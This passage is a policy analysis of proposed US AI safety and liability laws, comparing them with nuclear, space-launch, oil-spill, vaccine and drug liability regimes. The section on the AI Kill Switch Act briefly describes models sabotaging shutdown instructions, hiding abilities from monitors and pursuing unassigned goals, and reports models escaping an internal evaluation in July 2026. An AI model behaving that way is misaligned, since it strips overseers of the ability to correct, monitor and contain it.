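The July bill also tries to define how much risk is acceptable, which the state laws avoid. Licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

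For the model with a 10 per cent chance of enabling 1,000 deaths, the expected toll is

0.10 × 1,000 = 100 deaths.

At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life, that amounts to $1.37 billion. If the model's benefits over the two years were worth $5 billion, its mitigation would be acceptable under this definition, and would remain so even if the developer had refused to install a $1 million filter that would halve the risk, because the definition compares total benefits with total risk. Judge Hand's formula and the British duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable would both require the filter. A better definition would compare the cost of each further safeguard with the risk it would remove.

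The Secretary may stop a model without weighing its benefits, so the definition does not limit that power. But it could affect which models the Secretary hears about. An evaluator must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The model in this example passes, so its evaluator would have no duty to refer it.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The new version also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Obernolte has not formally backed the revision, but he and Trahan are still talking.

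### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the lowest harm figure of any of these proposals. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after an incident in which the model's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Economic damage is broader than the property damage that the state laws count and would presumably include lost sales.

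But the Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The bill requires companies to be able to respond in stages, and suggests measures for use when there is credible evidence of a coming incident. In the example, the government would have to wait for the attack, and then argue that giving a terrorist useful answers was "conduct" of the model that caused the deaths.

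The bill works better for loss of control, where the government can act without waiting for deaths. It can stop a model as soon as the model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from a monitoring system or pursues a goal nobody gave it. Such incidents may give warning of a catastrophe while there is still time to prevent it.

Even here, an exclusion for "structured testing" could be a problem. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion covered its models' escape in July 2026, because the escape began during an internal evaluation. The government's best answer would be that the bill describes red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs.

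Once the Secretary gives an order, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill states no burden of proof, so in practice a company that disputes the incident would have to persuade the Secretary or the judges that the order was wrong.

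### Federal standards and prior approval

The two newest proposals would let the government act before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside AI companies would test them before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

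The draft also includes emergency orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes these as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It promises due process but gives no standard of proof. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would be available almost immediately after enactment, while most other measures would take 18 months. During those 18 months, the government could stop a model but would have few agreed standards for deciding when to do so.

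Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, after checks by independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could improve on the informal practice by setting out in advance what companies have to show. OpenAI did not have that information when it waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely.

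Their comparison mentions no harm figure for either proposal and notes that neither would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a Senate draft described only in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would let the federal government block models and would also remove state AI laws.

| Proposal | Harm figure | Who decides | Who has to prove the case | How fast |
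|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Federal court | Commerce Department | When the court rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | As soon as the developer receives the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million; none for loss of control | Homeland Security Secretary | No stated burden; company must challenge the order | At once, but only after an incident |
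| SAFE AI draft | None reported | Commerce Secretary | Developer has to meet federal standards | Emergency power almost as soon as the act passes |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | Federal regulator | In effect, the developer | No order needed; an unapproved model stays unreleased |

### Whether a 10 per cent risk is imminent

In ordinary English, an imminent event is about to happen. If the 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over the two years, the chance of an attack within t years is

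1 − 0.9^(t/2).

| Period | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Next 7 days | 0.1% |
| Next 45 days | 0.6% |
| Next year | 5.1% |
| Two years | 10% |

A judge applying the ordinary meaning under Anthropic's draft would probably look at the first row or two and refuse the order. The department could apply again when intelligence agencies found a group with a laboratory and a plan, but by then the group might already have gotten everything it needed from the model, and blocking the model would do little to prevent the attack.

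The July FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition applies to the risk rather than the attack. Anyone can ask the model for help today, so the 10 per cent risk is already present and the Secretary could act. Read literally, though, the definition makes almost every catastrophic risk from an existing model imminent. Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, so a judge might require something more before treating a risk as imminent.

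Neither extreme is satisfactory. A legislature could call a risk imminent if waiting for the normal procedure would lose the last good chance to prevent the harm. When people use a model through the developer's servers, that chance lasts until a would-be attacker gets the crucial help. If anyone can download the model, the chance ends on the day of release, because no order can recall the copies. The risk from a downloadable model could therefore be imminent just before release, even though an attack might be two years away.

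### When the experts disagree

Suppose the word "imminent" does not prevent the government from acting, but the company disputes the estimated risk. The government's experts put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, the company's experts put it at 1 in 10,000, and neither side can show that the other is wrong.

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who could not choose between the two estimates would have to leave the model on the market. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the same evidence would probably be enough for the Secretary to stop the model, and a court would uphold the order if the Secretary had explained why the higher estimate was more convincing. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator who was still unsure could keep a new model with the same evidence against it from reaching the public by withholding approval.

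These results would be the same whether the harm figure were 10 deaths or 900, because the feared attack would kill 1,000 people. The figure affects the result only when the likely death toll is close to it, or when officials fear many smaller attacks that would not count as a single incident.

The ordinary civil standard of proof, more likely true than not, should apply to the claim that the model creates a serious risk. A judge who instead asked whether an attack was more likely than not would never stop this model, because the chance of an attack is only 10 per cent. If the government stopped ten such models, on average nine would never have led to an attack. The orders could still have been right, just as it is right to ground an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

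Waiting is unlikely to give a judge much better evidence. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices ran longer than a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last, and its results still did not show whether AI helped them. If the government lost whenever the science was unclear, it would therefore be unable to stop most models most of the time, including some dangerous ones.

The better compromise is to let an official stop a model at once, then require a court to decide soon afterwards whether to confirm the order, without deferring to the official. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days. A similar limit would put the case before a neutral judge, as Anthropic wants, much sooner than the FRONTIER Act does. Congress would still have to specify how likely a catastrophe must be to justify keeping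 the model off the market.

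## Liability in nuclear power, space launch and other hazardous industries

For several dangerous industries, Congress has decided in advance who pays the victims if precautions and regulation fail to prevent a disaster. The arrangements differ in whether victims must prove fault, who pays and up to what amount, and how they use figures for harm.

| Industry | Must victims prove fault? | Who pays | Upper limit | What the figures do |
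|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Depends on state law, but not after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners | About $16.3 billion per accident | Set insurance, cap liability and ease proof |
| Space launch | Depends on ordinary law | The launch company's insurers, then the federal government if Congress agrees | At most $500 million of required insurance, then about $4 billion of federal money | Set insurance |
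| Oil spills | No | The company responsible, then a fund financed by a tax on oil | A cap on damages, which gross negligence removes | Cap liability |
| Vaccines | No | A fund financed by a tax on each dose | $250,000 for a death; other limits for injuries | Cap payments and decide who qualifies |
| Drugs | Usually the victim must show a defect or an inadequate warning | The manufacturer | No general federal cap | None |

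### Insurance for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to assure the public of compensation after a nuclear accident and to remove a barrier to private investment (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Companies had been unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them.

The Price-Anderson Act sets up layers of funding for an accident at a large reactor. The first is $500 million of private insurance, which every site must carry. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

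If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess. The limit is $158 million per reactor, and Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme:

95 × $158 million = $15 billion.

A 5 per cent surcharge can bring the two layers together to about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability stops there.

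Reactor owners would pay the $15 billion only after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* requires them to show each year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or enough cash flow. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. To pay victims sooner, the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money and recover it from the owners later.

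If damages exceed the cap, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". The president must propose a compensation plan, and Congress may tax the nuclear industry to pay for it. But the statute doesn't set aside any money, so compensation above the cap would depend on a future vote in Congress.

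Damage from a nuclear accident could easily exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, roughly half that amount. No American accident has come close to the cap. The largest payout, after Three Mile Island, was about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

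These amounts apply only to reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts. Smaller reactors are excluded from the shared layer, and liability for an accident at one is capped at $560 million. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would have a far lower cap than a plant with a single 100-megawatt reactor, although it could produce more than four times as much electricity. The computing threshold in the state AI laws has the same weakness because it also measures size instead of danger.

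### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

The Price-Anderson Act also has a harm threshold, called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the NRC finds that an accident met it, reactor owners cannot defend themselves by arguing that they were not at fault or that the victim's own conduct contributed to the injury. They also lose any immunity as a public body or charity. Victims can sue until three years after they discover their injury and its cause, even if a state deadline has passed.

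The accident must meet two numerical tests, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. The first, on the release of radiation, is met if someone outside the site received, or could have received, a dose above a listed level, such as 20 rem to the whole body (roughly 65 years of natural background radiation) or 30 rem to the thyroid. It is also met if at least 100 square metres of land outside the site was contaminated above certain levels.

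The second test concerns harm outside the site, and any one of these findings meets it:

- Five or more people died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the accident.
- One person suffered at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffered at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffered $5,000 or more in damage, and the total was at least $1 million.

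Damage here includes the cost of protective measures and of being unable to use a property, so it is broader than the property damage in the state AI laws. The dollar amounts have not changed since 1968, when $5 million was worth more than $45 million in today's money. Inflation has made this test much easier to meet, and will slowly do the same to the $1 billion threshold for AI.

Under the regulation, none of these numbers is a safety limit. The NRC chose them separately from its health and safety rules, which are much stricter, so a plant that releases half the listed amount may still have broken its licence. The NRC also warns that the numbers do not mark a dose at which radiation begins to cause injury.

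A finding also does not guarantee payment. It removes arguments about blame but not the scientific dispute about cause. Victims must still prove that they were injured, that the accident caused the injury and how much they lost.

### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised some people living nearby to leave. Just over a year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Its *Determination* (1980) acknowledged that the accident was obviously extraordinary in the everyday sense of the word.

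The accident did not meet the first test because most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 75 millirem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body threshold. NRC staff also calculated doses for an imaginary person who always moved to wherever the radiation was strongest, and those were still between 4 and 25 times too low to meet the test.

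Lawyers for local residents proposed a more extreme case, arguing that a child at the site boundary who stayed downwind throughout 43 days of iodine releases would receive a thyroid dose that reached the threshold. The commissioners rejected this scenario as unrealistic. But they also declined to treat the threshold figures as exact cutoffs, because radiation measurements always have a margin of error. They would have considered the test met if a reasonable calculation had produced a dose in the tens of rem. A court could take a similar approach to an AI incident with about 50 casualties, although a statutory threshold of "more than 50" leaves it less room to do so.

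The commissioners made no finding on the second test. Residents claimed for mental suffering, lost business and falling house prices, and it was unclear whether Congress had meant such losses to count when little radiation had escaped. The accident had to pass both tests and had already failed the first, so a finding on the second would not have changed the result. The state AI laws also set two conditions, and the hospital attack probably meets only one of them. It causes enough harm but probably does not fit any of the listed routes.

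The decision satisfied few people. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the criteria reflected an "overly relaxed" view of radiation, and the commission agreed to reconsider them. It proposed changes but eventually withdrew them. In 2000 it rejected a petition that the advocacy group Public Citizen had filed 21 years earlier, and the 1968 criteria still apply.

The ruling had limited practical effect. Insurers had already paid evacuated families' living expenses, and they later settled a class action over economic losses, both without the special finding. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed about 2,000 claims from residents who said radiation had made them ill, because the evidence did not show that they had received large enough doses. A finding in their favour in 1980 would not have helped them, because they would still have had to prove causation.

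### Space launch and the maximum probable loss

The amount of insurance a company must buy for a space launch depends on a probability threshold. The FAA bases the amount on its estimate of the "maximum probable loss", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* defines as the greatest loss reasonably expected from the launch. A loss is "reasonably expected" if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for deaths, injuries and damage among the public, or at least 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property at the launch site.

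Suppose the FAA simulates a launch many thousands of times and gets these results, which are invented:

| Loss to the public | Chance per launch |
|---|---|
| $60 million or more | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 million or more | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 billion or more | 1 in 100 million |

The company would have to buy $100 million of insurance. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* stresses that this amount is not the maximum possible loss. In the example, a $1 billion accident would leave $900 million uninsured. The requirement for claims by the public cannot exceed $500 million, or the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost if that is less.

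The federal government may pay successful claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or about $4 billion now. It can do so only if Congress has provided the money or passed a law authorizing payment, according to the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*. SpaceNews reported that Congress had extended this arrangement to September 2028. The law does not change what victims must prove against the company. If debris lands in another country, treaties make the United States itself liable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*.

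The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an industry committee, recommends in *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) that the FAA change the probability threshold for required insurance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. Operators would no longer have to insure against the most remote accidents, and the required insurance in the example would fall to $60 million. The committee reports that requirements are often about $100 million and considers $300 million to $400 million unreasonable and probably unobtainable for the industry as a whole.

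The FAA also wants to keep valuing each casualty at $3 million. At that value, $100 million covers 33 casualties. If all 33 people died, the loss would be about $450 million at the Department of Transportation's usual value of $13.7 million per life. The required insurance therefore depends as much on how the FAA values a casualty as on the probability it chooses.

Outsiders can't easily check the calculation. The committee complained that the FAA had refused it full access to reports on the software behind the estimates. In 2012 Congress's auditors had recommended that the agency regularly reassess its method and consider using outside experts, according to the FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021). Still, someone who thinks $100 million is too little can say which probability or cost is wrong, which they couldn't do with a round number chosen without a calculation.

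### Oil spills

After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made companies strictly liable for spills. The company responsible must pay for the clean-up and for economic losses, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. For an offshore rig, the act originally capped damages at $75 million, a figure regulators have since raised for inflation. The company's liability for clean-up costs has no limit.

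A company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or by breaking a federal safety rule. The Price-Anderson cap has no such exception, so a reactor owner that ignored repeated warnings would have the same limit as one whose plant failed in an unforeseeable earthquake.

Whether a liability cap applies can change what a company pays by billions of dollars. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP said early on that it would not rely on the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent. Its settlement with the federal government and five states came to more than $20 billion, over 250 times the original cap.

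### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents brought many lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Families must claim from the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and they don't have to prove fault to claim. The fund pays $250,000 for a death. For an injury, it pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

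An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for instance, the fund presumes that the vaccine was responsible unless the government proves another cause. The patient therefore doesn't have to prove causation, which the Three Mile Island residents failed to do. The program also sets a minimum level of harm. An injury generally qualifies only if it lasts more than six months or requires both a hospital stay and surgery.

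Families who reject an award may still sue, but *Bruesewitz* bars them from arguing that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs as science advanced. The majority answered that regulators and the compensation program, which collects data on injuries, give manufacturers other reasons to improve them.

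### Drugs

Drug law comes closest to requiring proof of safety in advance. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. A drug can count as safe and still cause harm, and regulators accept serious side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill.

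Drug approval usually leaves the manufacturer open to lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm after an injection of an approved anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court let her keep a jury award of more than $6 million because the company could have strengthened the label's warning. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who could not have changed the warning because they must copy the original label.

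Trials miss rare dangers, which is one reason to keep both approval and liability. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, then by the rule of three the trial still can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later take the drug, that could mean 10,000 injuries. Regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck, whose liability was not capped, later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims.

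### What the figures do

The $500 million for a nuclear site and the maximum probable loss for a launch determine how much insurance a company buys. The cap on oil-spill damages limits what a company pays, and the nuclear harm test and the vaccine table make claims easier to prove. Separate rules, such as the NRC's licensing requirements and the FAA's limit on expected casualties, define how safely a company must operate.

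Liability sometimes depends on a safety standard that a regulator wrote for another purpose. In the Three Mile Island cases, a federal appeals court held that federal radiation limits determined the duty of care the plant's owners owed to the public. An oil company can also lose the cap on its liability by breaking a safety rule.

Unlike the figures in the older industries' liability laws, the harm threshold in the state AI laws has no effect on insurance or compensation. Rather arbitrary figures are tolerable in the older laws because a mistake changes who pays but leaves the safety rules fully in force. The state AI laws, by contrast, leave the safety rules largely to developers.

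### Whether caps weaken care

A company that will pay for only part of a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $90 billion in damage to the public. Preventing it would be worth $900,000 a year:

0.00001 × $90 billion = $900,000.

A $16.3 billion cap on liability lowers the figure to $163,000. The reactor's owner would pay less than the cap, because insurers cover the first layer and all the reactor owners share the second equally. The owner's share is at most $165.9 million, so prevention is worth only $1,659 a year to it.

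But an owner also loses its reactor in an accident. If the lost plant and the clean-up cost the owner $5 billion beyond its insurance, avoiding the accident is worth another $50,000 a year to it, thirty times the liability share. Sharing the second layer also gives every owner a reason to watch the others, since an accident at a rival's plant could cost it $165.9 million for each reactor it owns. These incentives help, but in this example they still come to far less than $900,000, so safety rules have to make up the difference.

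Estimates of how much the nuclear liability cap is worth to the industry vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the method and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office arrived at $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ mainly because nobody can directly observe the probability of very large accidents.

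Abolishing the cap would not make owners pay for all the damage, because a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article, and showed that it gives companies less reason to take care, much as a legal cap does. Japan's law gave the owner of the Fukushima plant unlimited liability, but the disaster still happened, and the company needed government money to compensate the victims.

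The best evidence that financial exposure changes behaviour comes from small firms. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover environmental damage. About 5 per cent of producers left the market, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. But Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that as American companies faced more claims over long-term hazards to workers, dangerous work moved to small firms with few assets to lose. Both results suggest that liability works best when the law also requires companies to prove they can pay.

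Research on medical malpractice tests caps more directly, with mixed results. Frakes and Jena (2016) found no evidence that the quality of hospital care declined after states capped damages for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that avoidable injuries to patients gradually rose in states that adopted such caps in the early 2000s. Neither result transfers easily to nuclear power, because doctors are sued often enough to learn from it, whereas every large American reactor has operated under a cap and none has had an accident costly enough to reach it.

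The main argument for caps is that some industries would not exist without them. The Congressional Research Service describes the limits as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power. In Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004), a representative of aerospace manufacturers said that the launch industry "would probably wither" without some way of sharing the risk with the government. Both industries benefit from these arrangements, so their predictions deserve some scepticism. Drug companies have also survived multibillion-dollar settlements without a general cap. The evidence from vaccines is much stronger, because manufacturers did leave the market.

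A liability cap that was necessary at first may not remain so. Insurers become more willing to cover an industry as its safety record grows, and the primary insurance for a nuclear site has risen from $140 million at the time of Three Mile Island to $500 million. Congress reconsiders the government's cover for launches every few years, but in 2024 it extended the Price-Anderson system for new reactors to 2065. Short extensions let lawmakers regularly reconsider whether an industry still needs help, but a long one suits reactors better because investors need decades to recover construction costs.

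The oil-spill rule is a good compromise for industries that need a cap. Careful companies can predict their largest bill, while a company that breaks a safety rule and causes a disaster pays for all of the damage, or as much as it can afford. The drawback is a long dispute over what counts as gross negligence. In BP's case, the court's finding came more than four years after the explosion.

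## Who pays for an AI catastrophe

A harm threshold can also shift the cost of a disaster away from developers or onto them. A 2026 Illinois bill would have freed developers from most liability for disasters with at least 100 casualties. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable at a similar level of harm.

Neither is law, so the victims of an AI catastrophe would have to rely mainly on ordinary tort law. The Trump administration prefers such lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be or how to divide blame between the developer and the user (Eastland, 2026,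 *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

### The Illinois shield

Under the Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" if it published a safety protocol, followed it until releasing the model, and published a report on its safety assessments at release. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights, through weapons or through crimes by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. This definition was close to the one in the first version of RAISE.

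The shield blocked negligence claims, which victims would be most likely to bring. They could still sue for recklessness, which means the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Suppose the nerve-agent company carelessly omits an important test, and an attack using its model kills 200 people. The company would lose the shield if its protocol had promised the test, but if the protocol never mentioned it, the families would have to prove recklessness. The bill required the company to follow its protocol only before release, so it could carelessly break its promises to monitor users afterwards and keep the shield.

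OpenAI testified for the bill in the spring. Anthropic opposed it and called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when the law assigns liability for highly dangerous activities, and that the bill set the bar very low. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, polled people in Illinois and found that 90 per cent opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired report quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*.

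In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a later post by Miller. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it could help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for support. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which required safety reports only from developers that wanted the shield and would have done almost nothing without it.

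The bill missed its deadline for leaving committee, and the senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 instead, with support from both companies. SB 315 has no such shield, though Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that it does not give individuals a right to sue.

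### The hundredth casualty

Under SB 3444, a developer could have owed more for 99 casualties than for 100. Suppose a careless but not reckless company enables a chemical attack that kills 99 people, and courts award an average of $5 million per death. The company owes $495 million. If one more person dies, it owes all 100 families nothing. The company would therefore have reason to argue for a higher casualty count, and the families for a lower one.

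The shield would also have distorted decisions before any attack. Suppose two safety projects each remove a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack. The first project prevents an attack that would kill 50 people, and the second prevents an attack that would kill 5,000. At $5 million per death, ordinary negligence law makes the first project worth up to $250,000 a year to a careless company and the second up to $25 million. Under the shield, the first would still be worth up to $250,000 a year, but the second would be worth nothing.

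Other laws also limit liability for the largest disasters. The Price-Anderson Act does so for nuclear reactors, but reactor owners must first contribute billions of dollars to compensate victims. SB 3444 included no fund to compensate victims for the claims it took away.

### Proposals to make developers pay

The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) treats frontier AI development like blasting or storing explosives, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. Developers would be liable for an event, or a year's events together, that caused any of these:

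- 100 or more deaths;
- serious injury to 500 or more people;
- $1 billion or more in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The hospital attack, with 30 deaths, 60 serious injuries and $700 million in damage, falls below all the numerical thresholds but would probably qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The 10,000 false invoices described earlier could reach a damage threshold if a year's events are added together and stolen money counts as property damage.

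This bill also treats 99 deaths differently from 100, but more sensibly. Victims ordinarily have to prove fault or a defect, but once the harm reaches the threshold, they only have to prove that the model caused it. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model "acted on its own", or use contracts to pass the cost to its business customers.

The federal proposals set no minimum level of harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems of any size. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect is nominally strict, because the developer would owe compensation even if it had taken "all possible care". But a plaintiff who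 claims the design was defective must usually prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. There may be no known safer design for a frontier model, so this could be as hard to prove as negligence.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

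The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The word "unintended" suggests that developers could not escape liability by saying they never wanted the model to act as it did, but it leaves unclear whether reasonable care would be a defence. "Unintended" also describes an agent that breaks into a bank by mistake much better than it describes the hospital attack, in which the model followed its users' instructions.

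| Proposal | Fault standard | Harm covered | Main defences or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, if the developer met the publishing conditions | 100 casualties or $1 billion, by listed routes | Having published and followed a protocol |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Strict liability | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion or disrupted infrastructure | The model did not cause the harm; a model's autonomy is no defence |
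| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken warranty or product defect | Harm of any size from an AI system | No safer design; an obvious danger; harm caused solely by someone else's modification |
| CLAIM Act draft | Strict liability | Harm by AI agents to third parties | Reasonable care is no defence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Liability without intent; role of care unclear | Models' unintended actions against third parties | The action was not unintended |

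A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability could be criminal as well as civil. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing further legislation that includes company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

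### When the loss is larger than the company

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year.

But the company's owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year.

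Spending $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk would be well worthwhile for society but not for the owners, who have reason to spend only a tenth of what the danger justifies.

The problem is worse for safeguards that make a disaster smaller without preventing it. An early-warning system that cut the loss from $1 trillion to $200 billion would be worth $80 million a year to society but nothing to the owners, who would lose the whole $100 billion either way.

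The victims would not receive $100 billion either. Much of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, most of which would disappear after a catastrophe. If the company had $20 billion in cash and equipment, the victims would get two cents for each dollar they had lost. To help fill such gaps, the AI LEAD Act lets victims sue the business that used the model if the developer is insolvent. That might help if the user was a large bank that had an accident, but not if it was a terrorist group.

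An extreme enough disaster could destroy the courts or leave nobody alive to bring a claim. An AI company's expected liability for human extinction is therefore zero, whatever standard of fault the law uses.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

Victims must also connect the harm to the model. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes this connection as hard to prove. After a nerve-agent attack, the attackers may be dead and their computers destroyed. If investigators recover their conversations with the model, the company can argue that the attackers would have succeeded with textbooks or a rival's model.

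The earlier risk model shows how this can defeat a claim. If a group's chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the share of successful attacks that would not have succeeded without the model is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

| The model multiplies the chance of success by | Attacks that needed the model |
|---|---|
| 1.42 | 30% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.62 | 62% |

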